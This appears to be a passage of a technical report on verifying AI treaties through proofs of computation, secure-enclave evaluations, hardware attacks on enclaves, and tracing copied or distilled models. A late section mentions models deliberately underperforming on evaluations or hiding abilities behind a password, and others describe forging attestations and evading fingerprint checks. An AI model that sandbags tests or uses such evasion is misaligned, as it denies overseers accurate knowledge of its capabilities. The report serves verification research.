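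Their ratio of 249 for zkLLM seems too low. It compares the 47.8 seconds needed to prove a single layer with a baseline of 0.19 seconds, which is about how long all 32 layers should take to run. They estimate that proving all 32 layers would take 25.5 minutes, which is roughly 8,000 times the baseline.

### Where the computation goes

Xia and colleagues measured six proof systems in November 2026 to find out what makes them slow. One cause is that AI chips get most of their speed from units that multiply 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while proofs use finite-field numbers of 31 to 64 bits, or about 256 bits in systems based on elliptic curves. A 32-bit processor has to split a 256-bit number into eight pieces, so the simplest way to multiply two such numbers takes 64 smaller multiplications, plus a reduction modulo the prime.

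A proof must also account for every intermediate value, which an ordinary run discards almost immediately. For one LoRA step on a model with 7 billion weights, VeriLoRA allocates about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, while the weights take up 14 gigabytes at two bytes each. The job fits on one chip only because the program handles one layer at a time.

The prover then has to show that the values it used match its commitments. For the fixed weights, this took VeriLoRA about 11.5 seconds whether the text had 64 tokens or 2,048. For the intermediate values, the time rose from 6.2 seconds to 54.6 seconds. Longer texts therefore reduce the time per token spent on the weights, but they also produce more intermediate values.

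Memory limits more often prevent a proof from running than slow it down. In Xia and colleagues' measurements, moving data took at most 8 per cent of proving time. But a LoRA step on 2,048 tokens with a 13-billion-weight model did not fit in a 40-gigabyte chip's memory, though it finished in 327 seconds on an 80-gigabyte chip. Sable ran out of memory on a 96-gigabyte chip when Solberg tried a text of about 32,000 tokens. FlashProve handles a much larger model on one 80-gigabyte chip by loading the weights one layer at a time, but the host computer needs about 290 gigabytes of memory.

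### Proving 300 steps out of a million

Suppose a training run has a million steps and costs $100 million, and the verifier asks for proofs of 300 steps chosen at random. The verifier would then have a 95 per cent chance of catching a prover that falsified 1 per cent of the steps.

| Cost of proving a step, relative to training it | Computation for 300 proofs | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 50 times | 1.5 per cent of the run | $1.5 million |
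| 1,000 times | 30 per cent of the run | $30 million |
| 500,000 times | 150 runs | $15 billion |

The 50-fold figure is for inference, and nobody has reached it for training. The 1,000-fold figure is for LoRA, which leaves most of the weights unchanged, so a full training step would be harder to prove.

Verifying a short run takes more compute relative to the run itself, because short runs need as many checks as long ones. With 100,000 steps instead of a million, the same 300 proofs would take 15 per cent of the run's compute if proving a step takes 50 times as much compute as running it, and 300 per cent if it takes 1,000 times as much.

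Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that the overhead must be a single-digit percentage to make economic sense for the largest models, and they rule out doubling the cost. This limit is their judgement, and no state or company has committed to it. At a 5 per cent limit, proving a training step could cost at most 167 times as much as performing it in the million-step run, and 17 times as much in the shorter one. Rival states might accept a higher overhead if both bore the same burden, since neither would fall behind. But the measurements of determinism come from NVIDIA chips, and a state that uses other chips might face a higher cost.

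If proving an answer cost 90 times as much as running the model to produce it, the same limit would allow a company to prove about one in 1,800 of its answers. If the company used a forbidden model for 1 per cent of its answers and could not predict which ones it would have to prove, the verifier would have a 95 per cent chance of finding out after about 540,000 answers.

The proposal by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues stays within single digits, or close to it, by proving very little. For a 100,000-step run costing $100 million, they suggest the following checks:

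| Check | Number | Cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | 10,000 | $12 | $120,000 |
| One layer, forwards or backwards | 500 | $60 | $30,000 |
| Six consecutive layers | 100 | $360 | $36,000 |
| An entire step | 10 | $14,000 | $140,000 |

The total is $326,000, about a third of 1 per cent of the budget. An estimated $15,000 to $25,000 would be enough for a treaty that only limits computation.

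The proofs themselves take a lot of computation for how little they cover. The estimate for a full training step assumes only 2,048 tokens, which a single chip could train on in about 12 seconds. The proof takes about 7,000 chip-hours, roughly two million times as long, even though it samples only a few thousand entries from most of the matrix products. A step on 10 million tokens would need a longer proof or a check of only part of the batch.

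Most of the proposal's cost comes from preparing for checks that may never happen. Determinism accounts for 1.6 to 8.2 per cent of the budget, and hashing the intermediate values should add 0.5 to 1.5 per cent, which would bring the total to between $2 million and $10 million. The hashing estimate assumes an improved program. The current one adds 1.6 to 3.3 per cent, which would raise the upper end of the total to nearly 12 per cent of the budget.

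### Storage, proof size and delay

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that storing the weights from 100 training steps of a model with 405 billion weights would take 81 terabytes and cost about $50,000 a year, which is negligible for a large developer. Storing all 100,000 steps would take 81 petabytes and, at the same price per terabyte, cost $50 million a year, so a developer would probably save occasional checkpoints and recreate most old steps from them.

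Proof size and checking time are easier to manage. A FlashProve proof for a 1,024-token request is about 18.8 megabytes and takes about 21 seconds to check on one processor thread. To prove two million such requests a day, the prover would need about 215 H100 chips. The verifier would receive 38 terabytes of proofs a day and need nearly 500 threads to check them. A state could afford this. Sable's proofs are larger, at 135 to 346 mebibytes, and take 19 to 40 seconds to check.

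A state worried about quantum computers may prefer proofs that rely only on hash functions. In one comparison by Xia and colleagues, switching from elliptic curves to hashes made a proof about seven times as large, but cut proving time by a third and checking time by about 60 per cent. The two versions also used different finite fields, so the switch to hashes may not explain the whole difference.

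At FlashProve's reported speed, proving a full batch of 24 requests takes almost four minutes, which delays users only if they need the proof before acting on a reply. An overhead of 8.2 per cent would add about a week to a developer's three-month training run. The seven-hour proof of an entire step would take 25 minutes on 16,384 chips, and the developer could run it on separate chips while training continued.

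The need for determinism also restricts how developers work, especially when they split a layer's computation across the chips in a server. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found that the available deterministic methods for combining the results lose 64 to 89 per cent of the communication bandwidth. They expect a purpose-built program to recover most of this, but nobody has tested one at full scale.

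### What better software and new hardware could change

Better software can still make proofs faster, cheaper and smaller. Proving four 4,096-token texts together took Sable only 2.7 times as long as proving one, which reduced the price from 6.4 to 4.4 cents per text. Solberg reduced the proof for one text from 360 to 135 mebibytes by reorganising the commitments. If companies served models that already used suitable integers, the prover could collect the intermediate values during the normal run instead of recalculating them.

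Progress may not be steady. Xia and colleagues made four changes to zkLLM that should have made it faster, but the proving time only fell from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds, because some of the changes slowed it down. The slowest part also differs between proof systems, so no single improvement would help them all.

Faster hardware has the same limitation. One design that Xia and colleagues reviewed made sumcheck about eight times faster on a graphics chip, but the whole proof was only 1.3 to 1.6 times faster because the other parts were no faster. Only three of the 20 accelerators in their review had been tested on neural networks, and those networks were all image models. Chips with more memory would allow proofs for longer texts and larger models, which faster arithmetic alone would not.

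The network device that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose also needs new hardware. It must hash at least 400 gigabits of traffic a second, about five times the rate they estimate for NVIDIA's BlueField-3 network card. They expect custom chips designed for verification to take six to ten years to reach data centres. Proof methods have changed substantially within a few years, so a chip built for today's methods could be obsolete by the time it arrived. Programmable hardware and existing AI chips are safer choices, even if they are slower.

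## Can a secure enclave let a rival test a model without seeing it?

A zero-knowledge proof takes so much computation because the verifier trusts only mathematics. If the verifier also trusts a chip, a secure enclave can run the same model at nearly full speed. In *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) put the usual slowdown at 5 to 7 per cent. They work for Tinfoil, which offers enclaves.

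A prover might claim that its model scores below an agreed level on a test of weapons knowledge. To check this, the prover supplies its weights and the verifier supplies its questions, both encrypted. Both sides approve the program that will ask the model the questions and grade its answers. The chip decrypts everything inside the enclave, runs the program, signs a statement of what it ran and releases only the score. Unlike in the zero-knowledge protocol of Liang and colleagues, the questions stay secret, so the verifier can reuse them.

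Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe the procedure in practice:

1. One side starts the enclave on a computer that it owns or rents. In principle, this gives it the power to switch the enclave off but no other privilege.
2. Each side asks the enclave for a signed hash of its software and compares it with the value it expects.
3. If necessary, each side uploads a mock version of its model or test, so that the other can write code that fits it.
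4. Each side uploads its real code and its secret material.
5. Each side reads the other's code and approves it.
6. The enclave runs the approved code and sends the result to the agreed recipients.

The code may be secret too. Trask, Messing and colleagues let each side black out parts of it, as long as the hidden parts call only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The other side can then be fairly confident that the hidden lines will not leak its data.

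### From the key in the chip to the signed score

The manufacturer burns unique secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. When the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control, from the firmware through the operating system to the test program. The chip keeps a running record in the form of a hash chain:

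new record = hash(old record, hash of the next layer)

The enclave also creates a new pair of encryption keys. It puts the public key in a report with the record, and the chip signs the report.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) lists three checks that each side makes before sending anything. The signature must lead back to the manufacturer's certificate, the record must match the approved software, and the report must contain a random number the checking side has just supplied, so that nobody can reuse an old report. The verifier then encrypts its questions with the enclave's new public key, so only that enclave can read them.

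To protect the weights, *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic, proposes a separate key server that releases the decryption key only after checking the enclave's report. The paper describes a reference design, not a working system. It warns that the server must stop accepting old versions of the enclave program, because an attacker could otherwise start a version with a known flaw, get a valid report for it and use the flaw to take the weights.

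A hash identifies a program only to someone who can match it to source code they have read. The best solution is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the published code gets exactly the same file. The hash also covers only what the designers chose to include. If they leave out a setting, an operator can use it to change how the program behaves without changing the hash. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, reports that the security firm Trail of Bits found such gaps to be a major source of vulnerabilities in WhatsApp's enclave design.

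Large models also need AI chips. According to *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), enclaves on ordinary processors can use these chips but cannot protect data in the chips' memory. NVIDIA's H100 is an AI chip that protects its own memory. It signs a report with its own certified key, and the enclave on the main processor checks this report before setting up an encrypted connection to the chip. Most of the slowdown comes from this connection, because the H100 computes at close to full speed.

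In *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), the enclave signs a statement that ties the score to the hashes of the model, the test program and the questions, and publishes it in a public log. An enclave that later serves users loads only weights with the same hash, and it can sign each answer together with the score. This shows that the model answering users is the one the inspectors tested, and it takes far less computation than a zero-knowledge proof.

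However, an enclave's report covers only that enclave. Gloria Z points out that the same machine could run a second enclave with a different model, and calculates that 1 per cent of a 10,000-chip data centre could perform 10^24 operations in about 100 days.

### From GPT-2 to Gemini

Researchers have gone from a toy test to a commercial model in two years.

| Test | Model | What the evaluator brought | Hardware |
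|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, 2024 | GPT-2 | Five rows of a public biology dataset | H100 with an AMD processor |
| Schnabl and colleagues, 2025 | Llama-3.1-8B, quantised to 4 bits | 500 prompts from each of three public tests | Amazon's Nitro enclave, without an AI chip |
| Pour Demain, 2026 | GLM-5.1, about 744 billion weights | Tools for reading activations | Eight H200 chips |
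| Google with AVERI and the Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Unreleased prompts | H100 with an Intel processor |

Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the first test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files into the enclave, running the model and returning the result took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time preparing and approving the computation. Trask, Messing and colleagues still consider legal agreements and code review the main bottleneck in 2026. Rival states would probably take much longer, since each would expect the other's code to contain a trap.

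Schnabl and colleagues showed that the complete protocol works, but it was slow without an AI chip. Their enclave produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary AI chip, and cost about 48 times as much per token.

A test by Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, removed most of the doubt about size. Besides using questions and answers, the test copied out the model's activations as it ran. McCann-Sayles and Verma report that the enclave slowed this work by about 33 per cent, compared with 6.7 per cent for ordinary use of the same model. Normally the AI chip replays a recorded sequence of instructions for each token. The tool for reading activations turns this shortcut off, so many more instructions must cross the encrypted connection.

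Google announced its test in August 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) explains that evaluators previously had to either show the developer their questions or get the developer to hand over the weights. Google's test was the first enclave test in which both sides used real secrets. AVERI, an evaluation institute, drew prompts about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards from a reserve that no model had ever processed. The Singapore institute used its own prompts about harmful content in a local context.

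In AVERI's test, the enclave released the model's answers, not just a score, and AVERI's staff evaluated them. If a company tested a rival's model for weapons knowledge, the answers might themselves be dangerous, so a program inside the enclave would have to mark them.

Trask, Messing and colleagues also disclose three weaknesses. Google could not rewrite its software to use only open-source components in the time available, so AVERI could not inspect all of it. Outsiders could not reproduce the builds of the enclave's operating system, because they require private signing keys. And Google's own service checked the attestation. AVERI accepted the arrangement knowing that some code was uninspected, which is reasonable for an institute working with a willing company. A rival state could not accept it, because Google supplied the model, the building, part of the unseen code and the check on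 the enclave.

### Attacks on the hardware

An enclave keeps its working data encrypted in ordinary memory modules outside the processor. In autumn 2025, researchers disclosed several attacks on this memory that used an interposer, a small device placed between a memory module and its slot.

| Attack | Products affected | Access needed | What the attacker gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap and Battering RAM (2025) | Enclaves on servers with DDR4 memory | Physical | Secrets from enclave memory |
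| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel's and AMD's latest enclaves, on DDR5 memory, and through them NVIDIA's | Physical, plus control of the operating system | Signing keys for attestations |
| MilanLaunchy and BadFuse (2026) | AMD's EPYC Milan processors | Software only | The seed behind a chip's signing key |

*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces the TEE.fail and Battering RAM attacks to a shared weakness. The processor always encrypts identical data at the same address in the same way, so patterns in the encrypted data can reveal secrets. The equipment for TEE.fail cost less than $1,000, according to CyberInsider. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) reports that the attack takes three minutes.

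Losing the signing keys is worse than losing any one secret, because it lets attackers forge attestations. SecurityWeek reports that attackers could also use keys obtained this way to run AI workloads without the protection that NVIDIA's attestation is supposed to guarantee. Some of the keys came from fully updated machines that Intel's and AMD's systems rated as trustworthy, according to The Hacker News (2025).

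A few months before these results, Schnabl and colleagues wrote in *Attestable Audits* that memory encryption keeps physical attackers away from the data. They expected their protocol to work on Intel's and AMD's enclaves too. The attacks show that memory encryption does not reliably protect data on those enclaves, but they did not target the Amazon enclave used in the prototype.

Intel and AMD responded to TEE.fail with security advisories. A full fix requires changing the encryption circuits inside the processor, so the vendors cannot deliver it to existing chips as a software update.

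*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes the May 2026 attack, which used software alone, with no interposer, to take over the security processor inside an EPYC Milan chip and read out the secret seed. Because the manufacturer fixes this seed in the chip, an update cannot restore trust in a chip whose seed has leaked.

### When the adversary owns the building

*TEE Anchor* notes that machines in closely guarded data centres are harder to attack physically. Guards are a good defence for a bank that rents computers from a large cloud company, but under a treaty the guards may work for the attacker.

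A cloud company usually both runs the software that manages customers' virtual machines and has physical possession of the hardware. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's enclaves, makes explicit that an enclave protects customers from that software but relies on the company not to attack the hardware. A state that hosts the test controls both, and has a strong motive to attack the hardware.

If the test takes place in the prover's building, the prover could use a stolen key to sign a report for the approved program while running a weaker decoy model on an ordinary computer. The verifier would encrypt its questions for what it believed was an enclave, and the prover would read them. If the test takes place in the verifier's building, the verifier could steal the weights in the same way.

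A state could buy another chip of the same type as the one used in the test and extract a key from it at leisure in its own laboratory. The two sides can make such a key useless by registering the public keys of particular chips in advance and rejecting signatures from all others, but they would then have to guard those chips from then on.

The prover's building is probably the better of the two locations, because the verifier can replace leaked questions but the prover can't take back stolen weights. The verifier would then need something besides the attestation to trust the score, such as inspectors watching the machine throughout the test.

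### Whose chips, and whose keys?

Even if nobody has tampered with a machine, its users must trust the manufacturer. Trask, Messing and colleagues write that the host and the chip maker would have to collude to defeat an enclave. Most companies can dismiss that possibility, but a government may be able to order both to cooperate, and Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American. In a post, Gloria Z notes that anyone who can certify a chip's key could, in principle, produce valid reports for software that never ran, without having the chip. Gloria Z concludes that states probably cannot accept a system that relies only on vendors from one country.

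The risk depends on whose model is being tested. If the model is American, a Chinese verifier has to consider that the US government may have obtained a signing key and forged the score. If the model is Chinese, China has to consider that the chip may contain a hidden function that leaks the weights.

The second risk is easier to reduce. If the machine were in an isolated room in China with no network connection, and the American inspectors left with only a printed score, a hidden function would have almost no way to get the weights out. But the Chinese side would have the chip, so the inspectors would have to worry about a physical attack on it.

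Some of the lowest-level firmware is also closed-source, so nobody outside the vendor can rebuild it from source. Trask, Messing and colleagues point out that every customer receives the same firmware, which prevents an operator from singling out a victim. This is less reassuring if a government can force the vendor to sign a special version for one machine.

### A shared room, two machines or an open chip

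The two states could run the test in a facility that they guard together. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order" and expect it to need years of development. They meant facilities that would rerun parts of training as well as run tests. A facility for tests alone could be much smaller. Pour Demain's test needed only eight AI chips, which fit in one server, and two teams of guards could watch one server continuously.

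The two parties would still face the conflict that arose over information barriers for warheads. After the test, the verifier would want to examine the machine and the prover would want to destroy it.

The second alternative is to run the test on two machines, one from each side's suppliers, and accept the score only if both produce it. Schnabl and colleagues suggest using several kinds of enclave, but note that this makes a leak more likely because one compromised enclave is enough to cause it, whereas a false result requires every enclave to fail. If each machine independently had a 10 per cent chance of being compromised, the chance of a false score would be at most 1 per cent, but the chance of a leak would be 19 per cent.

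For rival states, the gain in accuracy is greater than in these figures. The US might corrupt the American machine and China the Chinese one, but the two states want opposite results, so their machines are unlikely to produce the same false score. The loss of secrecy is also greater, because each state has to assume that its rival will use its machine to leak secrets if it can. Using two machines therefore makes sense only in a room that only the score can leave.

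Different chips round numbers differently, so the two sides would also have to use one of the exact methods developed for re-execution or agree in advance how far the scores may differ.

Open hardware would address the cause of the problem. Gloria Z lists several projects that publish designs for security chips, including OpenTitan and Caliptra, and notes that some of these designs are already in commercial products such as Chromebooks. A chip could also derive its identity from tiny physical manufacturing variations, so the vendor would never have to create or store its secret key.

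Open hardware is the most attractive long-term option, but the furthest from being ready. Publishing a design does not show that the factory followed it, and these projects cover small security components rather than whole AI chips. A jointly guarded room is more realistic for a test in the next few years.

### When a faithful test means little

If the chip is genuine, nobody has attacked it and both sides have read all the code, the signed score shows that a particular model gave answers that earned that score from a particular program. But as Bicakci writes, attestation "does not certify that the model made a good decision".

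In tests by Schnabl and colleagues, the 4-bit version of Llama scored 51.4 per cent in the enclave on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while the unquantised version scored 58.9 per cent on an AI chip. Part of the gap came from answers that the marking program could not read. When the researchers left these out, the score in the enclave rose to 57.4 per cent. Their protocol can attest that the smaller model comes from the larger one, and they propose to treat an audit of the smaller model as a valid approximation of an audit of the larger. This is risky when the prover wants a low score, as it would on a test of weapons knowledge, because quantisation and unreadable answers both help it pass.

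Chance can also shift a score on a 500-question test by about 4 percentage points in either direction, so a result just below the limit is weak evidence that the model's true score is below it.

Keeping the test questions secret prevents a prover from training its model on them to manipulate its score. Trask, Messing and colleagues cite 2026 research by Schaeffer and colleagues, which found that models score higher on tests that appear in their training data and that the effect is greater for larger models. A prover that wanted its model to look harmless could instead train it to get leaked questions wrong.

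But a model may do badly on purpose even if its developer has never seen the questions. Schnabl and colleagues cite 2025 research on models that intentionally underperform in evaluations. A model could recognise a test because few ordinary users ask hundreds of unrelated questions about pathogens. It could also withhold its ability until it receives a hidden password, as in the earlier example. In either case, the enclave would correctly attest to the low score.

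The questions may also miss the ability that matters. A model that fails a written test about viruses might succeed if it could search the literature, run software and work on the problem for a week. Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of evaluation is still at an early stage, and that many important properties may remain impossible to verify even if the security problems are solved.

A verifier can get a more meaningful result by asking for more access. It could disguise its questions as ordinary requests, give the model tools, fine-tune it inside the enclave to bring out hidden abilities, or read its activations, as Pour Demain did. Each of these gives the prover more code to review, and the last could reveal a lot about how the model works.

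## Can a copied or modified model be traced to its source?

A signed test score applies to one exact set of weights. If the developer later fine-tunes the model, the verifier cannot tell from the new hash whether the result is a light revision of the inspected model or something else. The verifier then needs evidence of descent, meaning that one model was derived from another.

A state would want the same evidence if it suspected that a rival's new model was a stolen copy or an imitation of its own. A model's descent also matters for limits on computation, because the record of a training run that starts from an older model doesn't include the operations used to train the older model.

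A fingerprint is a feature that identifies a model and its derivatives. It may be in the weights or in the text the model produces, and developers can also plant one.

### Comparing weights

Fine-tuning a model changes its weights very little. *HuRef* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) treated all of a model's weights as one long list and measured how closely two models' lists point in the same direction, with identical directions scoring 100 per cent and unrelated ones about zero. Ten models built on Meta's LLaMA-7B scored between 99.5 and 99.9 per cent against it, including one with extensive further training in Chinese. Four independently trained models of the same size scored below 1.6 per cent. When Zeng and colleagues trained a derivative so that its weights pointed away from LLaMA-7B's, its performance soon fell to the level of guessing.

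A developer can disguise the direction more easily by renumbering the hidden units in each layer. Each unit computes one number, and the units' order is arbitrary, so renumbering them changes the list of weights but not the model's answers. Zeng and colleagues therefore derived three quantities that renumbering does not change. On these, the ten derivatives scored at least 91 per cent and the four unrelated models at most 3.2 per cent. The gap is wide, but four unrelated models are too few to show how often the method would mistake an independently developed model for a copy.

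Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, found a way to calculate that risk using the arbitrary order of the units. Suppose a layer has five hidden units. The test pairs each unit in model A with the most similar unit in model B, using each unit once. If B descends from A, each unit in A still resembles the unit with the same number in B, so the pairing comes out as 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. If the two models started from separate random weights, their numberings are unrelated. All 120 possible orders are then equally likely, so the original order has a 1 in 120 chance of appearing. This is the p-value, the probability that unrelated models would match at least this well.

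Real layers have thousands of units, so the test measures how closely the pairing follows the original order and then combines the p-values from all the layers. The result is exact whatever data the models were trained on, as long as the starting weights were random and the training procedure treated all units in a layer alike.

Zhu and colleagues compared all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same architecture. They detected all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for the computer to store (below about 10^−308). Unrelated pairs had unremarkable p-values, such as 0.36 and 0.60. One of the related models had trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train its parent.

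This version assumes that nobody has renumbered the units since. A second version works even if someone has. It pairs the units twice, using two different numbers that each unit computes, and checks whether the pairings agree. Renumbering changes both pairings in the same way, so it doesn't affect whether they agree. The second version doesn't give an exact p-value, but its results for the 141 unrelated pairs were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as true p-values would be. It still detected a derivative after Zhu and colleagues retrained any one of the derivative's 32 feed-forward layers from scratch. It also works on pruned models, which have had parts removed, and identified which layers Meta had kept from Llama 3.1-8B when it made a smaller model.

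*REEF* (2024) instead compares two models' activations on the same inputs. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey, recommends comparing activations on the grounds that fine-tuning, pruning and merging can defeat comparisons of weights. Zhu and colleagues' results show that the survey is too pessimistic about fine-tuning and pruning, at least in the cases they tested.

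A match does not show who copied whom. If two states had both built on the same open model, their models would match even though neither had stolen anything.

### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu model

In July 2025 a group calling itself Honest AGI accused Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model on Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) set out the evidence in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*. They measured the spread of the weights in four attention matrices at each layer, which gave four curves per model, and then correlated each curve with the corresponding curve from another model. The correlations between Pangu and Qwen were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. Most other pairs among the twelve models they examined fell between 0.3 and 0.7.

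Huawei's research lab denied the accusation, saying that Pangu was not based on further training of another manufacturer's model, according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). Zhang (2025) reports that the accusers also pointed to a Qwen copyright notice in Huawei's published code. Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reports the lab's reply that it had used other open-source code in line with the relevant standards. The notice is weak evidence because a developer can reuse a model's code without reusing its weights. The analysis later disappeared from GitHub, where the group had posted it, according to The Decoder.

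The correlation justifies suspicion but is not proof. Each curve has only one point per layer, and models with similar designs may have similar curves even if neither was copied from the other. Within the Qwen family, correlations ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, so the method does not cleanly separate related from unrelated models. Yoon and colleagues call a coincidence extremely unlikely but do not calculate its probability. Both companies have published their weights, so anyone could apply Zhu and colleagues' second test, which should give much stronger evidence either way. Rival states could not use that test on each other's models if they kept them secret.

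### Comparing outputs

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, offer a test that needs only text. The verifier sends the same prompts to the inspected model and to the deployed service, collects several replies from each, and counts the positions at which two replies contain the same token. It then calculates

distance = agreement within the first set + agreement within the second set − 2 × agreement between the sets

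Suppose two replies from the same source agree at 12 of 50 positions on average, and two replies from different sources agree at 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. To test whether chance could explain a distance this large, the verifier shuffles the replies between the two sets many times and recalculates the distance each time. If only 4 of 1,000 shuffles give 6 or more, the p-value is about 0.005.

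Gao and colleagues' test typically detected quantised or watermarked models 77 per cent of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, using 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each. When a model had been fine-tuned for a single pass through 1,000 examples, the test detected the change more than half of the time. They then tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models, for less than $1 each. The test flagged 11 as deviating from the weights that Meta had released, compared with the one or two expected by chance.

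The test suits the claim that the deployed model is the inspected one. However, *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used it to check resellers of well-known models, warns that a pass covers only the prompts tested and does not certify that the service is faithful. A state that recognised the inspectors' prompts could send them to the approved model and all other prompts to a different one.

Similar text also does not prove that one model descends from another. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found that independently trained models with similar data can behave more alike than a model and its own derivative. Their alternative relies on the order in which the original model was trained on its data. A language model retains recent training examples best, while older ones fade without quite disappearing, like the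 older writing still faintly visible under the new on a palimpsest.

The owner of the original model takes a sample of its training documents, measures the probability the suspect model assigns to each one, and calculates how those probabilities correlate with the documents' positions in the original training run. Developers normally shuffle their data, so a model from a separate run should show no correlation. A model derived from the original should assign slightly higher probabilities to later documents.

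The correlation is only between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many documents. For n documents and a correlation of ρ, the result lies about ρ × √n standard deviations from zero. With 10,000 documents, a correlation of 0.01 is one standard deviation from zero and could easily be chance. With a million documents, it is ten standard deviations from zero, which chance would produce less than once in 10^23 tries.

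Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 derivatives of open models with 1 to 12 billion weights, including fine-tuned models and merged models, which average the weights of several models. The p-value was 10^−8 or lower in all but six cases. In one test, the signal remained detectable after further training on 2.3 trillion tokens, although detecting it took 256 million tokens of queries. The method also exposed an error in the public documentation of a widely used research model, which was supposedly trained on a dataset without duplicates but had almost certainly trained on the version with duplicates (p = 10^−60).

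The test works best if the suspect model's operator discloses token probabilities, though the test can also estimate them from ordinary replies. If the owner has only published text from the suspect model, it can repeat the last part of its own model's training on reshuffled data and check which version assigns the text a higher probability. With 640 tokens from a model with 7 billion weights, the median p-value was 0.0014, but results varied widely. In trials on very small models, this form of the test stopped working once the suspect model had been fine-tuned on about 1 per cent as much data as the original training run used.

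The p-values are exact only if the owner reports the true training order. A dishonest accuser could measure the suspect model's probabilities, sort its own documents to match them and claim that this was its training order. A rival should therefore accept the test only if the accuser committed to the order before the suspect model appeared. To limit disclosure, Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest revealing the order of only some documents, such as Wikipedia articles.

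### Planting a fingerprint

A developer can also train a model to give a particular answer to a secret prompt. In instructional fingerprinting, an early version, the prompt is an instruction to decrypt a meaningless message, and the model replies with a word that other models would be unlikely to give. To test a suspect service, the owner sends it the prompt and checks the reply for that word. Later schemes use natural-looking questions and can plant many fingerprints in one model.

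An accuser could cheat here too, by searching a rival's model for odd answers and claiming to have planted them. *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique* describes a way to prevent this by using a hash to choose the answer to each prompt. Suppose the hash assigns each of ten prompts one of 256 words. An unrelated model would give three or more of the right words by chance about seven times in a million.

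Fine-tuning often erases planted fingerprints. In *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025), the detection rate for instructional fingerprints fell to between 0 and 40 per cent after fine-tuning on conversations in French. The rate for the paper's own scheme stayed at 100 per cent. That scheme trains the model to leave a statistical pattern, or watermark, in its text on chosen subjects, so detection does not depend on one memorised answer.

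These tests mostly cover ordinary changes to a model. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, examined ten schemes on the assumption that the operator of the suspect service wants to evade detection. Operators evaded eight of them completely, one 94 per cent of the time and one 65 per cent of the time, while the model stayed useful to ordinary users. Four assumptions failed:

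- The suspect service will pass on the planted answer word for word. Seven of the ten schemes relied on this.
- A memorised answer looks like any other answer from the operator's side.
- The owner's test prompts look like ordinary users' questions.
- Only the owner can learn the statistical pattern in a watermark.

The scheme with the 65 per cent figure was a watermark, so watermarks are the most promising type but are not yet reliable. A state that runs its own model has all the control that Nasery and colleagues gave their adversary and would probably keep trying for longer, so planted fingerprints are useful against careless thieves but not against governments.

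### Why distillation is the hardest case

In distillation, a developer trains a new model, the student, on the answers of an existing one, the teacher. The student starts from its own random weights and receives only text from the teacher. Zhu and colleagues define two such models as independent, so their test should not detect a link between them, even when it works perfectly.

A model's text is a poor guide to its source because so many models have learned from each other. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) notes that most leading models may already have been distilled from one another, which makes it hard even to find clean examples for an experiment. Its method ranks candidate teachers by how well each explains the student's behaviour. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) similarly compares two candidates, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, for two students of DeepSeek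 models, and says the method can identify the true teacher "to some extent". A ranking always puts one candidate first, even if the real teacher is not on the list. The method in *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* does not need the teacher's weights, but its tests covered image models.

Detection works much better if the teacher's owner prepares for it. One common watermark secretly marks part of the vocabulary as green and makes the model slightly favour green tokens. A student trained on the watermarked text picks up this preference. If half of all tokens are green, 200 tokens of unrelated text should contain about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of about 7, so a count of 130 would be more than four standard deviations above the expected number.

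*WoE Wrote It?* (2026) tested this with two mixture-of-experts teachers. The detector flagged 79 and 81 per cent of their students' texts, compared with 1.4 and 1.3 per cent when the same teachers had no watermark. Xu and Robey (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, choose the teacher's tokens to make the mark as detectable as possible in a future student, with little loss of quality. Neither method can settle a dispute about answers that a teacher gave before its owner added the mark.

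| Method | What the verifier needs | Related models detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
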